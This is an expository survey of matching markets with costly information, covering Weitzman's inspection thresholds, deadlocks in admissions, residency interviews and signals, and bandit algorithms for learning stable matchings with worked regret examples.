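The threshold comes from a rule that the economist Martin Weitzman published in 1979. It is the value a student would already need to have in hand to be indifferent about inspecting a college. A student holding 4 would gain another 4 from college 1 half the time, so the expected gain is 2, which equals the cost of inspecting. The best plan is to inspect colleges in descending order of threshold and stop once the best value found exceeds every remaining threshold.

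If all three colleges would admit the student, starting with college 1 is worth 2.58 on average, compared with at most 2.08 for starting anywhere else. If college 1 would not admit them, starting there wastes 2. A student who does not know which case applies therefore risks a loss wherever they start.

Students who knew every college's admission cutoff could decide which colleges to inspect. A college's cutoff is the lowest priority among the students it admits, so students could use the cutoffs to see which colleges would admit them, much as shoppers use prices to see what they can afford. Immorlica and colleagues prove that an outcome is regret-free stable exactly when it comes from cutoffs that clear the market, meaning that demand for each college fits its places. Under Weitzman's assumptions, such cutoffs always exist. They are hard to find because they depend on what students will want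 after inspecting, and students need the cutoffs to decide what to inspect.

### The Caltech–MIT deadlock

Immorlica, Kanoria and Lu, in *In Which Matching Markets do Costly Compatibility Inspections Lead to a Deadlock?*, illustrate this circle with two students. Caltech and MIT each have room for Alice or Bob but not both. Caltech has admitted Alice, who would rather go to MIT, and MIT has admitted Bob, who would rather go to Caltech. MIT will have room for Alice only if Bob turns MIT down, and Caltech will have room for Bob only if Alice turns Caltech down.

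A made-up example shows why neither student wants to inspect first. Suppose each student's favourite college is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0, the other college is equally likely to be worth 6 or 0, and each inspection costs 1. If MIT is open to Alice, she should inspect it first. This gives her 5 on average after inspection costs, compared with 4.5 if she starts with Caltech, because she doesn't need to inspect Caltech if she finds that MIT is worth 10. If MIT is closed to her, inspecting it wastes 1. Alice therefore waits to hear what Bob decides, while Bob, whose favourite is Caltech, waits for Alice for the same reason.

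Immorlica, Leshno and colleagues prove that for any mechanism that starts with no information beyond the number of places, there are markets in which at least a fixed fraction of students must inspect the wrong things. This holds even if students are honest and inspect whatever the mechanism tells them to.

Immorlica, Kanoria and Lu find that large random markets, like the two students in a circle, lock up, through long chains of people waiting for one another. In their model, two people inspect each other only if each is the other's favourite remaining option. Suppose the two sides are of equal size and lists average K names. Someone with an offer is typically waiting for K/2 people they would prefer, each of whom is waiting for another K/2. If inspections never succeed, the chain keeps growing when (K/2)² exceeds 1, that is, when lists average more than two names. If some inspections succeed,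 lists can be longer before the market locks up.

### What a platform can do

Shorter lists reduce deadlock, and some dating platforms limit how many profiles a user can view or like in a day. But people with short lists may find nobody suitable on them. In the model, the number of matches is highest when lists are as long as they can be without causing deadlock. A platform can also encourage people to inspect several options in parallel, or make differences in qualifications more visible, so that people can better judge who is likely to accept them.

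Another approach is to estimate the cutoffs from earlier years. Most programmes at the University of Sydney publish theirs before students apply and commit to admitting every applicant above them, according to Immorlica, Leshno and colleagues. The university absorbs any error by letting class sizes vary. Tel Aviv University publishes two thresholds for each programme, one that guarantees admission and one below which rejection is certain, so only students in between have to wait. Grenet and colleagues propose a single release day for Germany for the same purpose.

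A new market has no data from earlier years, but its organizers could survey a random sample of students, estimate demand and publish the resulting cutoffs for everyone else. The sampled students would have to inspect colleges they might never be able to attend, so each student would prefer that someone else be sampled.

Published cutoffs are less useful where admission depends on essays or interviews, as it does for residency programmes, because applicants cannot work out their own priority. Deadlines keep the residency market from stalling by making applicants and programmes interview before they know which matches are realistic, so some interviews are wasted.

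### Serial dictatorship

Under serial dictatorship, people choose one at a time in a fixed order from whatever is left, so nobody has to guess what is available. This sets it apart when people decide for themselves how much to learn. Sophie Bade proved in *Serial Dictatorship* (2015) that it is then the only strategy-proof, efficient and non-bossy mechanism for allocating houses and other objects that have no preferences of their own. Efficient means that no alternative could raise one person's expected welfare, net of information costs, without lowering someone else's. Non-bossy means that nobody can change what others receive without changing what they receive themselves.

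When preferences are known, other mechanisms also have these properties, including a trading rule in which each person starts with a house and people swap along cycles. Costly information undermines this rule because what a person can get depends on whether others want what that person owns. If Alice owned a place at Caltech and Bob owned one at MIT, they would be in the same deadlock as before.

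Suppose instead Alice chooses first. Both colleges are open to her, so she inspects MIT and then, if MIT is unsuitable, Caltech. Bob then inspects what remains. With the invented numbers, the procedure is worth 5 to Alice and 3.75 to Bob on average, and neither inspects a college they cannot have. However, a quarter of the time Alice takes MIT and Bob finds Caltech unsuitable. Bob would then like to inspect MIT, which ranks him above Alice, so the outcome is not stable. This procedure, called serial dictatorship, avoids the problem only if all the colleges rank students in the same order and students choose in that order.

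That condition also appears in *Matching Under Preference Uncertainty* (Ho, 2025), which models applicants who learn what they want only after receiving offers. Better information changes which offers applicants accept, and therefore how many offers each institution can make. Ho gives an example in which every applicant is at least as well informed as before, yet some end up worse off and none better off. Even when applicants fully know their own preferences, the result is guaranteed to be efficient only if all institutions share the same priorities.

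### Uncertainty about other people's preferences

*Centralized Matching with Incomplete Information* (Fernandez, Rudov and Yariv, 2021) shows that deferred acceptance can produce unstable matchings even when participants know their own preferences perfectly, simply because they are unsure of everyone else's. The side that proposes still does best by reporting its preferences truthfully, whatever the others want, so the problem comes from the side that receives proposals.

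In the paper's example, three firms propose to three workers. The workers do not know which of two equally likely situations they are in. The situations differ only in how the second firm ranks the first and third workers. Both have the same unique stable matching, and honest reports produce it. But in another equilibrium, the first and third workers both leave the first firm off their lists, and all three workers do better. Each of the two omits the firm because doing so gets them a better job in one of the situations. If they knew which situation they were in, one of them would want to list the first firm again, and this would no longer be an equilibrium.

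These equilibria do not arise if all firms agree on how to rank workers, but adding a few firms and workers to such a market can create them. Fernandez and colleagues take a market with n firms and n workers in which each side agrees on how to rank the other, and add k firms and k workers. In a market of 100 with ten newcomers on each side, an equilibrium can match 89 of the original workers with firms ten places higher on their lists. The theorem shows that such equilibria exist, but participants would have to find one, and honest reporting is also an equilibrium in all these markets.

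The advice to rank honestly still holds for residency applicants, because they propose. Programmes receive proposals and could in principle use such strategies. Roth and Peranson found that the submitted lists leave almost nobody with more than one possible stable partner. This does not prove that the lists are honest, because the lists submitted in the unstable equilibria of the three-by-three example also allow only one stable matching.

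### How interviews shape the reported results of the residency match

In 2020, 46% of new doctors from US medical schools matched with the first programme on their list, and 71% with one of their top three. Echenique, González and colleagues (2021), in *Top of the Batch*, point out that these figures are surprisingly high, because surveys suggest that doctors broadly agree about which programmes are desirable, and popular programmes have few places. They attribute the high figures to applicants ranking only the programmes that interviewed them. In a 2019 survey of 84 groups of applicants, the median number of interviews attended equalled the median number of programmes ranked in 63 groups, and the two medians differed by at most one in 81.

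Suppose 100 doctors apply to 100 hospitals with one place each. The doctors all agree on how to rank the hospitals, and the hospitals all agree on how to rank the doctors, so only one doctor can get their first choice. Now suppose that each doctor and hospital can hold two interviews. The top two doctors interview at the top two hospitals, the next two at the next two, and so on. Each doctor ranks only the two hospitals where they interviewed, and half of the doctors match with the first on their list. The assignments are the same as they would have been without interviews, but the reported share of first choices rises from 1% to 50%.

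Complete agreement in preferences is not realistic, and with ten interviews each, only 10% of doctors would match with the first programme on their list. Echenique and colleagues therefore simulate markets the size of the residency match, in which preferences are partly shared and partly personal. For most mixtures, about half of the doctors match with their first-listed programme. The simulations also reproduce Roth and Peranson's finding that nearly everyone has only one possible stable partner.

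Interviews can also make the match itself worse. In another of their examples, three doctors and four hospitals can each take part in at most two interviews, and all the hospitals rank the doctors in the same order. The third hospital interviews the two strongest doctors, who both go elsewhere, so its position stays empty. The weakest doctor likes that hospital best but cannot get an interview there, and is matched to their third choice. The clearinghouse cannot match this doctor with the third hospital because neither lists the other.

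In Echenique and colleagues' main model, doctors and hospitals learn nothing from interviews, which only limit whom they can rank. If they instead learn their personal tastes at interviews, the gap between their reported and true rankings grows. A high share of applicants matching with their reported first choice is therefore weak evidence that applicants are getting what they want.

### Preference signals

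When interview places are scarce, it helps residency programs to know which applicants are seriously interested. Applicants can now attach preference signals to a limited number of their applications, and each specialty sets the limit. In recent rounds, applicants have had 30 signals in orthopaedic surgery and 15 in internal medicine, where three are gold and twelve are silver. The signals can influence who gets an interview, but the matching algorithm does not use them.

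Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues (2017), in *Communication Requirements and Informative Signaling in Matching Markets*, examine how signals can help a market reach a stable matching with little communication. In the worst case, the amount each participant must learn and communicate grows in proportion to the size of the market. Their method reduces this to roughly the square root of the market's size, provided that one side's preferences have a large enough personal component. Each firm signals to the workers it especially likes and publishes a qualification requirement, which it raises as good applications arrive. Workers apply only where they meet the requirement or have received a signal, because their chances elsewhere are negligible. In a market of tens of thousands, each participant still needs hundreds of interactions.

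If participants fall into known tiers, two rounds are enough and the burden is much smaller. Everyone signals to their favourites among the partners they could easily get, and waits for signals from those who are harder to get. Each person then ranks only those they signalled to or heard from. Ashlagi and colleagues suggest that the residency match could give applicants similar guidance on where to signal.

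Residency signals only partly follow this design. They formally run one way, from applicants to programmes, so an applicant cannot rely on a more competitive programme to signal first and may use signals on programmes where they have little chance. The size of the allowance also changes what a signal means. One of three gold signals marks a programme as a favourite, but an allowance of 30 works more like a cap on applications if programmes mostly interview people who have signalled to them.

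A cap may still be useful. Babaioff and colleagues cite research showing that cheaper interviews, such as those held over video, can lead candidates to do too many and worsen the final matches. But applicants must send their signals before any interviews, so they have to choose where to look more closely using the same incomplete knowledge that the interviews are supposed to improve.

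## Learning through repeated matches run by a central platform

An employer who hires through a freelance site every week can learn which workers are a good fit by hiring them, instead of interviewing them first. Some of these matches will be poor, and while one employer tries out a worker, no one else can hire that worker. A platform that arranges all the matches can decide who tries whom, and when. This approach does not help people who match only once, such as residency applicants.

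### A simulated dating market

*Two-Sided Bandits and the Dating Market* (Das and Kamenica, 2005) was the first paper to combine bandit learning with two-sided matching. In its simulations, five women and five men go on dates for 30,000 rounds. The best partner on each side is worth 10 and the worst is worth 6. Everyone values a given partner equally, but nobody knows these values at the start, and each date gives only a noisy estimate of the partner's value. People usually choose the option that looks best but sometimes choose at random, which they do less often over time.

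Das and Kamenica compared three ways of arranging the dates. In one, everybody submits a ranking each round and a matchmaker runs deferred acceptance. In the other two, women ask men out, and each man either compares all his offers or has to answer each one as it arrives. With the matchmaker, every run settled on the stable matching, even when people started out choosing at random only 10% of the time. At the same starting rate, 32% of runs became stable when men could compare offers, and 5% when they could not. Raising the starting rate to 90% increased these figures to almost 100% and 22%.

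Noise caused less trouble than people having to guess who would accept them. In one setting, quadrupling the noise lowered the share of stable runs only from 66% to 60%. In one run, wrong guesses left the second-best man with the worst woman. He began by dating the best woman and turned everyone else down, so the other women learned not to ask him, and they still did not ask after the best woman left him for someone better.

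A matchmaker removes this guesswork. But everyone in these simulations had the same preferences, so there was only one stable matching, and deferred acceptance is less reliable when there are several.

### Players, arms and two measures of regret

Liu, Mania and Jordan (2020), in *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets*, simplified the problem so that only one side has to learn, and proved bounds on how much reward the players lose while learning. Their market has N players and K arms, with at least as many arms as players. Each arm has a fixed ranking of the players, which the platform knows. Player i's average reward from arm j is μ(i, j), which the player does not know. In each round the platform assigns every player a different arm, and each player sees a reward equal to that average plus random noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the worked examples below unless stated otherwise.

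On a freelance site, the employers are the players and the workers are the arms. A worker can see which task pays best, but an employer has to hire a worker to find out how good they are. The platform sees the rankings that players submit, but not their rewards.

Stable regret comes in two versions, one for each benchmark. If X(i, t) is the reward of player i in round t, then after n rounds

optimal regret of i = n · μ(i, best stable partner) − E[X(i, 1) + … + X(i, n)]

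pessimal regret of i = n · μ(i, worst stable partner) − E[X(i, 1) + … + X(i, n)]

where E denotes the expected value. The aim is for regret to grow only with the logarithm of n. Between 10,000 rounds and 1,000,000, ln n rises by just half, from 9.2 to 13.8, so the average loss per round almost vanishes.

### Explore-then-commit

The simpler of the two platforms that Liu and colleagues analyse works as follows:

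1. For the first hK rounds, the platform rotates the players through the arms, so that every player samples every arm h times and no two players meet at the same arm.
2. Each player ranks the arms by average reward so far.
3. The platform runs player-proposing deferred acceptance once on these rankings and repeats the resulting matching in every remaining round.

Many ranking errors do no harm. A ranking is valid if it places an arm above the player's best stable partner only when the player truly prefers that arm. If all the rankings are valid, every player ends up with a partner at least as good as their best stable one. If a player p ranks arm a above their best stable partner, then p truly prefers a, so in the player-optimal matching a must have someone it prefers to p, or the two would block it. The player-optimal matching is therefore stable under the submitted rankings too, and deferred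 acceptance gives every player a partner they rank at least as high as their best stable one.

So exploration only has to stop players from ranking a worse arm above their best stable partner. Let Δ be the smallest gap between any player's best stable partner and an arm that is worse for that player. After h samples of each, the chance that a particular worse arm has the higher average is at most exp(−hΔ²/4). There are at most NK such comparisons, which gives the bound

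optimal regret of i ≤ h · S + (n − hK) · D · NK · exp(−hΔ²/4)

Here S adds up, over all arms, how much less each is worth to the player than their best stable partner, with better arms counting as negative. D is the largest of these shortfalls. The first term is the loss from exploring, and the second is the expected loss from committing to a wrong matching. Liu and colleagues balance the two by setting

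h = (4/Δ²) ln(1 + nΔ²N/4)

or h = 1 if the formula gives less than that. With this choice, regret grows with the logarithm of n.

Suppose three employers (p1, p2 and p3) share three workers (a1, a2 and a3) for 10,000 rounds. Every employer earns 0.9 on average from a1, 0.7 from a2 and 0.5 from a3, and every worker prefers p1 to p2 and p2 to p3. The only stable matching is p1 with a1, p2 with a2 and p3 with a3. The gap in average earnings between one worker and the next is 0.2, so each employer needs about 571 samples of each worker, which takes 1,713 rounds. With a1 throughout, p1 would have earned 9,000. It loses 343 of that while exploring, and the bound allows for a further loss of up to 99 afterwards.

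Smaller gaps soon make this impractical. With a gap of 0.1, the formula gives about 1,733 samples per arm, or 5,199 rounds, more than half the available time. With a gap of 0.05, it gives over 14,000 rounds, more than the total available. The formula is conservative, though. If the noise is normally distributed, 571 samples leave about a 0.04% chance of ranking two arms with a gap of 0.2 in the wrong order, compared with the bound of 0.33%.

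A more serious difficulty is that the platform needs the value of Δ before learning starts. A bandit algorithm for one player can avoid this by exploring until the data look clear enough, but this platform cannot because it does not observe the rewards. It also makes everyone explore on the same schedule, so an employer who already knows that a worker is unsuitable must still hire them 571 times.

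### Ranking by upper confidence bounds

The other platform does not need Δ or n. In every round, each player scores each arm by its upper confidence bound, which is the arm's average reward so far plus a margin of √(3 ln t / 2T), where T is the number of times the player has received that arm by round t. Untried arms get an infinite score. Players rank the arms by score, the platform runs player-proposing deferred acceptance on these rankings, and each player updates their average for the arm they receive.

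Liu and colleagues prove that pessimal regret then grows only logarithmically. Their argument concerns the rounds in which the matching is not truly stable. In each such round, some player p and arm a form a true blocking pair while p is matched with another arm b. They call p, a and b a blocking triplet. Deferred acceptance always produces a matching that is stable under the submitted rankings, and arm a's ranking is correct, so p must have ranked b above a. This means b had the higher score, although a is the better arm. But p gains another sample of b by being matched with it in that round, which narrows b's margin.

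Each such mistake therefore produces data that help correct it, as in the single-player bandit problem. The standard analysis of that problem shows that a given triplet accounts for at most 5 + 6 ln n/Δ² rounds on average, where Δ is now p's gap between a and b. In rounds that no such triplet accounts for, the matching is stable, so every player gets a partner at least as good as their worst stable partner.

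In the market with three employers there are nine possible triplets, since each employer can confuse three pairs of workers. Together they allow for about 9,400 unstable rounds in the first 10,000, so the guarantee is weak over that period. Over 1,000,000 rounds they allow for about 14,000, or 1.4%. For markets in general, the bound on regret is of order NK ln n/Δ², where Δ is now the smallest gap between any two arms for any player. The bound is much better if every player has an arm such that the two rank each other first, in which case it is the same as for a player learning alone.

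The proof assumes that players rank by their scores. When there is only one stable matching, a single player who departs from this rule can gain at most a logarithmic amount.

### One player's near-indifference

In both bounds, a player's regret depends on other players' gaps. Liu and colleagues use a market with two players and two arms to show that this dependence is real. Player p1 prefers arm a1, player p2 prefers arm a2, and both arms prefer p1. The stable matching gives both players their first choice, but p2 gets a2 only if p1 does not take it.

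Suppose p1 earns 0.01 more from a1 than from a2, while p2 earns 1 more from a2 than from a1. For 10,000 rounds, the explore-then-commit formula requires about 16,000 samples per arm, which is more than the number of rounds. If the platform explores for 2,000 rounds instead, p1 still has about a 41% chance of ranking the arms incorrectly and keeping a2 for all the remaining rounds. On average, p1 loses about 43 over the whole period and p2 loses about 4,300. Learning their own preferences better would not reduce p2's loss, because it depends on whether p1 ranks the arms correctly, which p1 has almost no reason to care about.

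The UCB platform has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues simulated it in this market for 400 rounds, averaging over 100 runs, and found that regret rose as p1's gap shrank. In each round p1 can lose at most the gap, so when the gap is small, nearly all the loss falls on p2. If the gap were zero, p1 would get each arm about half the time, and p2 would lose about 200.

When the gap is exactly zero, no amount of data produces a ranking. In the two-by-two market the platform could break p1's tie in p2's favour, but in larger markets different ways of breaking ties favour different people. *Stable Matching with Ties* (2024) compares what each worker gets with the best they could get in any stable matching. In a market with N workers, a lottery over stable matchings alone can leave some worker with only about 1/N of that amount. A lottery that also includes unstable matchings can guarantee every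 worker a share of order 1/log N. Requiring stability in every round may therefore leave some players much worse off when players are close to indifferent.

### A mistake that does not correct itself

The UCB platform keeps pessimal regret low, but optimal regret can grow in proportion to time. Liu and colleagues show this with the three-by-three market that served earlier to illustrate deferred acceptance. The player-optimal matching there is p1–a1, p2–a2 and p3–a3. Suppose p3 wrongly ranks a1 above a3, while p1 and p2 rank correctly. Deferred acceptance then goes like this:

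1. p1 and p3 both propose to a1, and p2 proposes to a2. Arm a1 prefers p3 and rejects p1.
2. p1 proposes to a2, which prefers p1 and rejects p2.
3. p2 proposes to a1, which prefers p2 and rejects p3.
4. p3 proposes to a3, which accepts.

The resulting matches are p1–a2, p2–a1 and p3–a3. Although p3 made the mistake, they still get their true favourite, while p1 and p2 both drop to their second choice.

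As long as the other two rank correctly, p3 never samples a1 again. The margin on a1 therefore widens slowly as ln t grows, while the margin on a3 shrinks with every round, so p3 keeps ranking a1 first. This can happen without an unlucky run of rewards, because little-tried arms score high anyway.

With one player, a high score always leads to a trial, so trials soon correct an overestimate. In a market, the arm can reject the player, who then learns nothing about the reward, so the overestimate can persist. Li, Wang and Kong (2025), in *A Survey on Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*, give this as the reason the UCB platform can miss the player-optimal matching. The blocking-triplet argument does not rule this out. The matching p1–a2, p2–a1, p3–a3 is stable under the true preferences, so it has no blocking triplet, but it is the worst stable matching for the players.

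Liu and colleagues simulated this market too, averaging over 100 runs. For p1 and p2, each arm was worth 1 more than the next one down, while p3's gap between a3 and a1 was only 0.05. The optimal regret of p1 and p2 grew linearly. In a simulation like this, p1 and p2 occasionally try a3, which leaves a1 to p3 for a round. But with a gap of 1, each needs only about 14 such tries in 10,000 rounds, whereas p3 would need more than 5,000 samples of a1 to detect a gap of 0.05.

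Explore-then-commit avoids this trap because the platform makes p3 sample a1 whether or not a1 would have accepted, but this breaks stability throughout the exploration phase. Cen and Shah (2021), in *Regret, stability & fairness in matching markets with bandit learners*, explain that a platform that instead plays a stable matching of UCB rankings in every round can guarantee everyone low pessimal regret but not low optimal regret.

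### Negative regret

A player's expected regret can be negative in a market, unlike that of a player learning alone, who can never do better on average than the best arm. Among the three employers, p3's stable partner is a3, worth 0.5, but p3 averages 0.7 during exploration. Over 1,713 rounds p3 gains 343, exactly what p1 loses. If p1 or p2 later commits to the wrong worker, p3 can only gain again.

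Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran the UCB platform with 20 players and 20 arms, where all players ranked the arms the same way and all arms ranked the players the same way. The top-ranked player's regret levelled off, and the bottom-ranked player's regret was negative. In Das and Kamenica's dating market, when men could compare their offers, the lowest-ranked woman got 0.69 more per round than she would have in the stable matching, while every other woman did worse.

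Adding up regret across players can therefore be misleading. In the market with three employers, the losses and gains from exploration cancel exactly, so total regret is zero even though p1 is hundreds of points worse off. This matters for fairness and for whether the platform survives, since p1 and a1 would both rather deal with each other directly than wait for the exploration to finish.

### Platforms that see the rewards

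Many real platforms see something like a reward, such as a customer's rating, and can use it to decide when to stop exploring. *Regret Analysis of Sleeping Competing Bandits* (Uba and Yamaguchi, 2026) adapts a stopping rule from markets without a platform. For each player, the platform adds and subtracts a margin around each arm's average reward to get a range of plausible values. If no two ranges overlap for any player, the platform runs deferred acceptance. Otherwise it matches people at random for that round. The platform achieves logarithmic optimal regret without knowing the gap.

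In the market with three employers, if each reward is either 0 or 1, the ranges typically separate after about 775 samples per arm, or 2,300 rounds. The margins widen slowly with time, so the platform occasionally returns to exploring and reaches about 920 samples per arm by round 10,000. It needs these extra samples because it does not know the gap. Under this rule, one player with two almost equal arms still keeps the whole market exploring.

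Uba and Yamaguchi mainly study markets that people enter and leave, like couriers and orders on a food delivery platform. If arrivals and departures can follow any pattern, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows appreciably more slowly than the number of rounds. In their example, a permanent player shares two arms with a series of newcomers, each of whom leaves after a while, and both arms prefer whoever is new. Every newcomer has to try both arms, and in doing so takes the one that the permanent player should have, even if the permanent player already knows exactly what they want. If all the players are present for roughly the same number of rounds, and the number of arms is not too large, a version of the UCB platform again achieves logarithmic pessimal regret.

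A platform often doesn't need complete rankings, because some comparisons cannot affect the outcome. *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets via Super Stability* (Basu, 2025) studies markets where both sides are learning their preferences. The platform leaves a comparison undecided while the two options' confidence intervals overlap, and looks for a super-stable matching, one that stays stable however the undecided comparisons turn out. If it finds one, it uses that matching. Otherwise, it pairs participants in rotation to learn more.

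This guards against instability but not against a poor choice among stable matchings. In the three-by-three market, suppose the platform knows every preference except whether p3 prefers a1 to a3. The players' favourite matching is not super-stable, because p3 might prefer a1, and a1 prefers p3 to p1. The players' least favourite stable matching is super-stable, because it gives every arm its first choice. A platform that accepts any super-stable matching would therefore play this one without learning whether p3 prefers a1 to a3.

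### Who pays for exploration

The trap in the three-by-three market cannot occur if all the arms rank the players in the same order, because there is then only one stable matching. Deferred acceptance on the UCB platform then becomes serial dictatorship, in which players choose in rank order and each takes the remaining arm with the highest score. Wang and Li (2025), in *Optimal Analysis for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets with Serial Dictatorship*, analyse a method of this kind and prove that regret over T rounds is at most of order N log T/Δ² + K log T/Δ. The first term comes from rounds in which higher-ranked players try out a player's stable partner, and the second from the player's own exploration. The best earlier bound was of order K log T/Δ². With 3 players, 100 arms and a gap of 0.1, the factor multiplying log T falls from 10,000 to 1,300. The new bound has the same form as the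 best known lower bound, although Li, Wang and Kong note that the two define Δ slightly differently.

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Regret Frontiers and Externality Scheduling in Centralized Serial-Dictatorship Bandits*, ask how a platform can divide this loss among the players. They assume that the platform knows the shared ranking and must give every player an arm in every round. In the long run, any algorithm that works well across all such markets must let each player sample each arm not reserved for a higher-ranked player about (2/Δ²) ln T times, where Δ is the gap between that arm and the player's stable partner. The platform cannot reduce these numbers, but it can choose which arms the other players get during this sampling.

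In their example, p1 values a1, a2 and a3 at 1, 0.9 and 0, p2 values them at 0, 1 and 0.9, and p3 values them at 0, 0.99 and 1. All three players have different favourites, so the stable matching gives everyone their first choice. To be sure that a1 is best, p1 has to try a2 about 200 ln T times and a3 about 2 ln T times. p2 also has to try a3 about 200 ln T times. The platform can run the two long trials at the same time, which leaves p3 with a1, worth nothing to them. Or it can run them one after the other. Then p2 gets a1, also worth nothing to them, while p1 tries a2, and p3 gets a2, which is almost as good as their favourite, while p2 tries a3. The table gives each player's regret as a multiple of ln T.

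| Schedule | p1 | p2 | p3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trials at once | 22 | 20 | 202 | 244 |
| One after the other | 22 | 222 | 2 | 246 |

The totals differ by less than 1%, but a platform that minimised total regret would still choose the first schedule and leave p3 with most of the loss. The platform can also mix the schedules to reach any split in between. Xu and colleagues construct algorithms that achieve a chosen split without knowing the average rewards in advance, though only in the limit of many rounds. In simulations of 10 million rounds, a practical version that weighted all players equally still had about 23% more regret than the theoretical minimum. They also tested a method close to the UCB platform, in which each player in turn takes the remaining arm with the highest score. Its regrets were about 28, 33 and 252 on a similar scale, which leaves p3 even worse off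 than running both trials at once, and the method has no setting for changing how regret is split.

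## Learning when there is no central platform

On many freelance sites, employers approach workers directly, and no platform coordinates whom they approach. Players (the employers) can then collide by picking the same arm (a worker), and the loser receives no reward and learns nothing about the arm's value. Players also cannot see each other's estimates, so none of them knows when the others have finished exploring.

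One obvious approach, running UCB as usual and counting each rejection as a reward of zero, can work badly. *Dominate or Delete* (Sankararaman, Basu and Sankararaman, 2020) gives an example in which two players both earn most from a1, and both arms prefer p1. Player p2 can earn only a small amount ε from a2. Once p1 settles on a1, p2 should stay at a2, but a reward of ε is hard to tell from the zeros p2 collects at a1. The number of times p2 goes back to a1 therefore grows roughly as 1/ε². With ε = 0.1 and the margin used earlier for the doctor and the two clinics, p2 makes well over 1,000 futile attempts in the first 100,000 rounds. p2 could have avoided most of them by noticing that p1 keeps winning a1.

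### Conflict-avoiding UCB

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2020), in *Bandit Learning in Decentralized Matching Markets*, add this kind of observation to UCB. After each round, players see who won each arm, but not what anyone else earned. They also know which rivals each arm prefers to them, or can work it out from the collisions they lose. The algorithm goes as follows:

1. In the first round, every player picks an arm at random.
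2. In each later round, a player repeats their last choice with a fixed probability λ.
3. Otherwise, the player rules out every arm that was won in the previous round by a rival the arm prefers.
4. The player picks the remaining arm with the highest upper confidence bound, and updates their estimate if they win it.

The random repetition in step 2 prevents players from colliding forever. Suppose both players prefer a1, a1 prefers p1, and a2 prefers p2. If both start at a1, p1 wins and p2 must try a2 next. But p1 has never sampled a2, so p1's score for a2 is infinite, and p1 goes there too and loses. p1 must then return to a1, and p2 follows because it has never won a1 and so gives it an infinite score. Without random repetition, this cycle never ends, and one of them earns nothing in every round. The cycle breaks if one player happens to stay put while the other moves.

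When all arms rank the players in the same order, the algorithm works without step 2, and regret over T rounds is at most of order N²K log T/Δ². For general preferences, Liu, Ruan and colleagues prove only a bound on pessimal regret that grows as log² T, with an enormous constant. From any unstable matching, some sequence of at most N⁴ single moves leads to a stable one, and the proof relies on the right player moving at every step while everyone else stays put. With three players, this puts a factor of about 10⁶⁸ in the bound, even with the best choice of λ.

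The algorithm does much better in simulations. Liu, Ruan and colleagues ran it for 5,000 rounds in random markets with 5 to 20 players and as many arms. Larger markets took longer to settle, but the time needed grew far less than exponentially. But these markets were easy to learn in, because the gap between neighbouring arms was as large as the standard deviation of the noise.

### When all arms share one ranking

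Sankararaman and colleagues designed a method for markets where all arms rank the players in the same order, as workers might if they all preferred the employer who pays most. Players see only their own results, and use collisions to send each other information:

1. Everyone proposes to a1. The winner stays there while the losers try a2, then a3, and so on. The round in which a player first wins gives their rank.
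2. Players run UCB on their active arms, which at first means all of them. The first phase lasts one round, and each later phase is twice as long as the one before.
3. At the end of a phase, each player nominates the arm they won most often. The players ranked 2 to N then take turns trying every arm once, while everyone else stays on their nominated arm. A player whose turn it is loses only at arms that higher-ranked players have nominated.
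4. The player drops those arms for the next phase, and takes back any previously dropped arm that no higher-ranked player now nominates.

The top-ranked player never loses a collision, so they learn as if they were alone. Once they nominate the right arm in every phase, the second-ranked player drops that arm and can find the best of the rest, and the same happens down the ranking. An early mistake at the top can mislead everyone below, so step 4 lets players restore arms they have dropped. Because the phases keep doubling, signalling takes few rounds: 320 of the first 100,000 with five players and five arms. Regret is at most of order NK log T/Δ², and players don't need to know Δ or T.

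This argument requires an order in which players can settle one after another, but not necessarily a shared ranking. The market only needs to be α-reducible, meaning that whichever players and arms leave, those remaining include a player and an arm that rank each other first. That pair can settle, then another pair among the rest, and so on, so there is only one stable matching. The three-by-three market used earlier is not α-reducible. Player p3 and arm a3 rank each other first, but once they leave, no remaining pair does, because p1 prefers a1 and p2 prefers a2, while a1 prefers p2 and a2 prefers p1.

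*Decentralized, Communication- and Coordination-free Learning in Structured Matching Markets* (Maheshwari, Sastry and Mazumdar, 2022) removes the need for signalling in α-reducible markets. Each player uses a learning method that requires no assumptions about how rivals behave. However, the regret bound has an extra factor that can grow exponentially with the number of players. *A Survey on Bandit Learning in Matching Markets* also describes a version of the arm-dropping method that needs only the still weaker α-condition and has a regret bound of order NK log T/Δ².

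### Explore-then-Gale–Shapley

When there are several stable matchings, players would like a guarantee against the best one. Kong and Li (2023), in *Player-optimal Stable Regret for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*, provide one without a platform and without a term that grows exponentially in 1/Δ, which the previous result of this kind had. Players know T but not Δ, and see who won each arm. The method has three phases:

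1. **Numbering.** For N rounds, every player without a number proposes to a1. The winner of round t takes number t and proposes to a2 from then on.
2. **Exploration.** Players rotate through the arms, each starting from a different place, so no two collide. They do this for 2 rounds, then 4, then 8, with a one-round check after each stretch. In the check, a player whose confidence intervals are narrow enough to rank their N best arms proposes to the arm with their own number. A player who is not ready proposes to nobody. If everyone sees N arms matched, all the players are ready and they move on together.
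3. **Matching.** Each player proposes to the first arm on their estimated list, moves down one place after each rejection, and stays with an arm for as long as it accepts them.

In the last phase, the players run deferred acceptance in real time, which takes at most N² rounds if their rankings are right. Each player needs to rank only their N best arms, because an arm that has received a proposal always has a partner from then on, so once N arms have received proposals, every player is matched and the process stops.

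The bound on optimal regret is of order K log T/Δ², the same as for the central explore-then-commit platform, which had to know Δ. But the constants are much larger. In the earlier market with three employers and a gap of 0.2, exploration would not finish within 10,000 rounds. If the players plan for a million rounds, exploration typically ends after about 33,000, whereas the central platform's formula gives about 3,100. One player with two nearly equal arms can delay everyone, as on the platform that sees everyone's rewards.

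### Two sources of unavoidable regret

Sankararaman and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any decentralised algorithm that performs well across all markets, there are markets in which some player's regret is at least of order

max(N log T/Δ², K log T/Δ)

In these markets, all arms share one ranking and every player's stable partner is also their favourite arm.

The first term comes from collisions. A higher-ranked player must sample a lower-ranked player's favourite arm on the order of log T/Δ² times to be sure that the arm is not their own favourite. The higher-ranked player loses only Δ per test, but each test forces the lower-ranked player off an arm that may be worth far more to them than any other. All N − 1 other players displace the lowest-ranked player in this way. The second term comes from the player's own sampling, since they must try each of the other arms about log T/Δ²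 times and lose Δ each time, for a total of about log T/Δ per arm.

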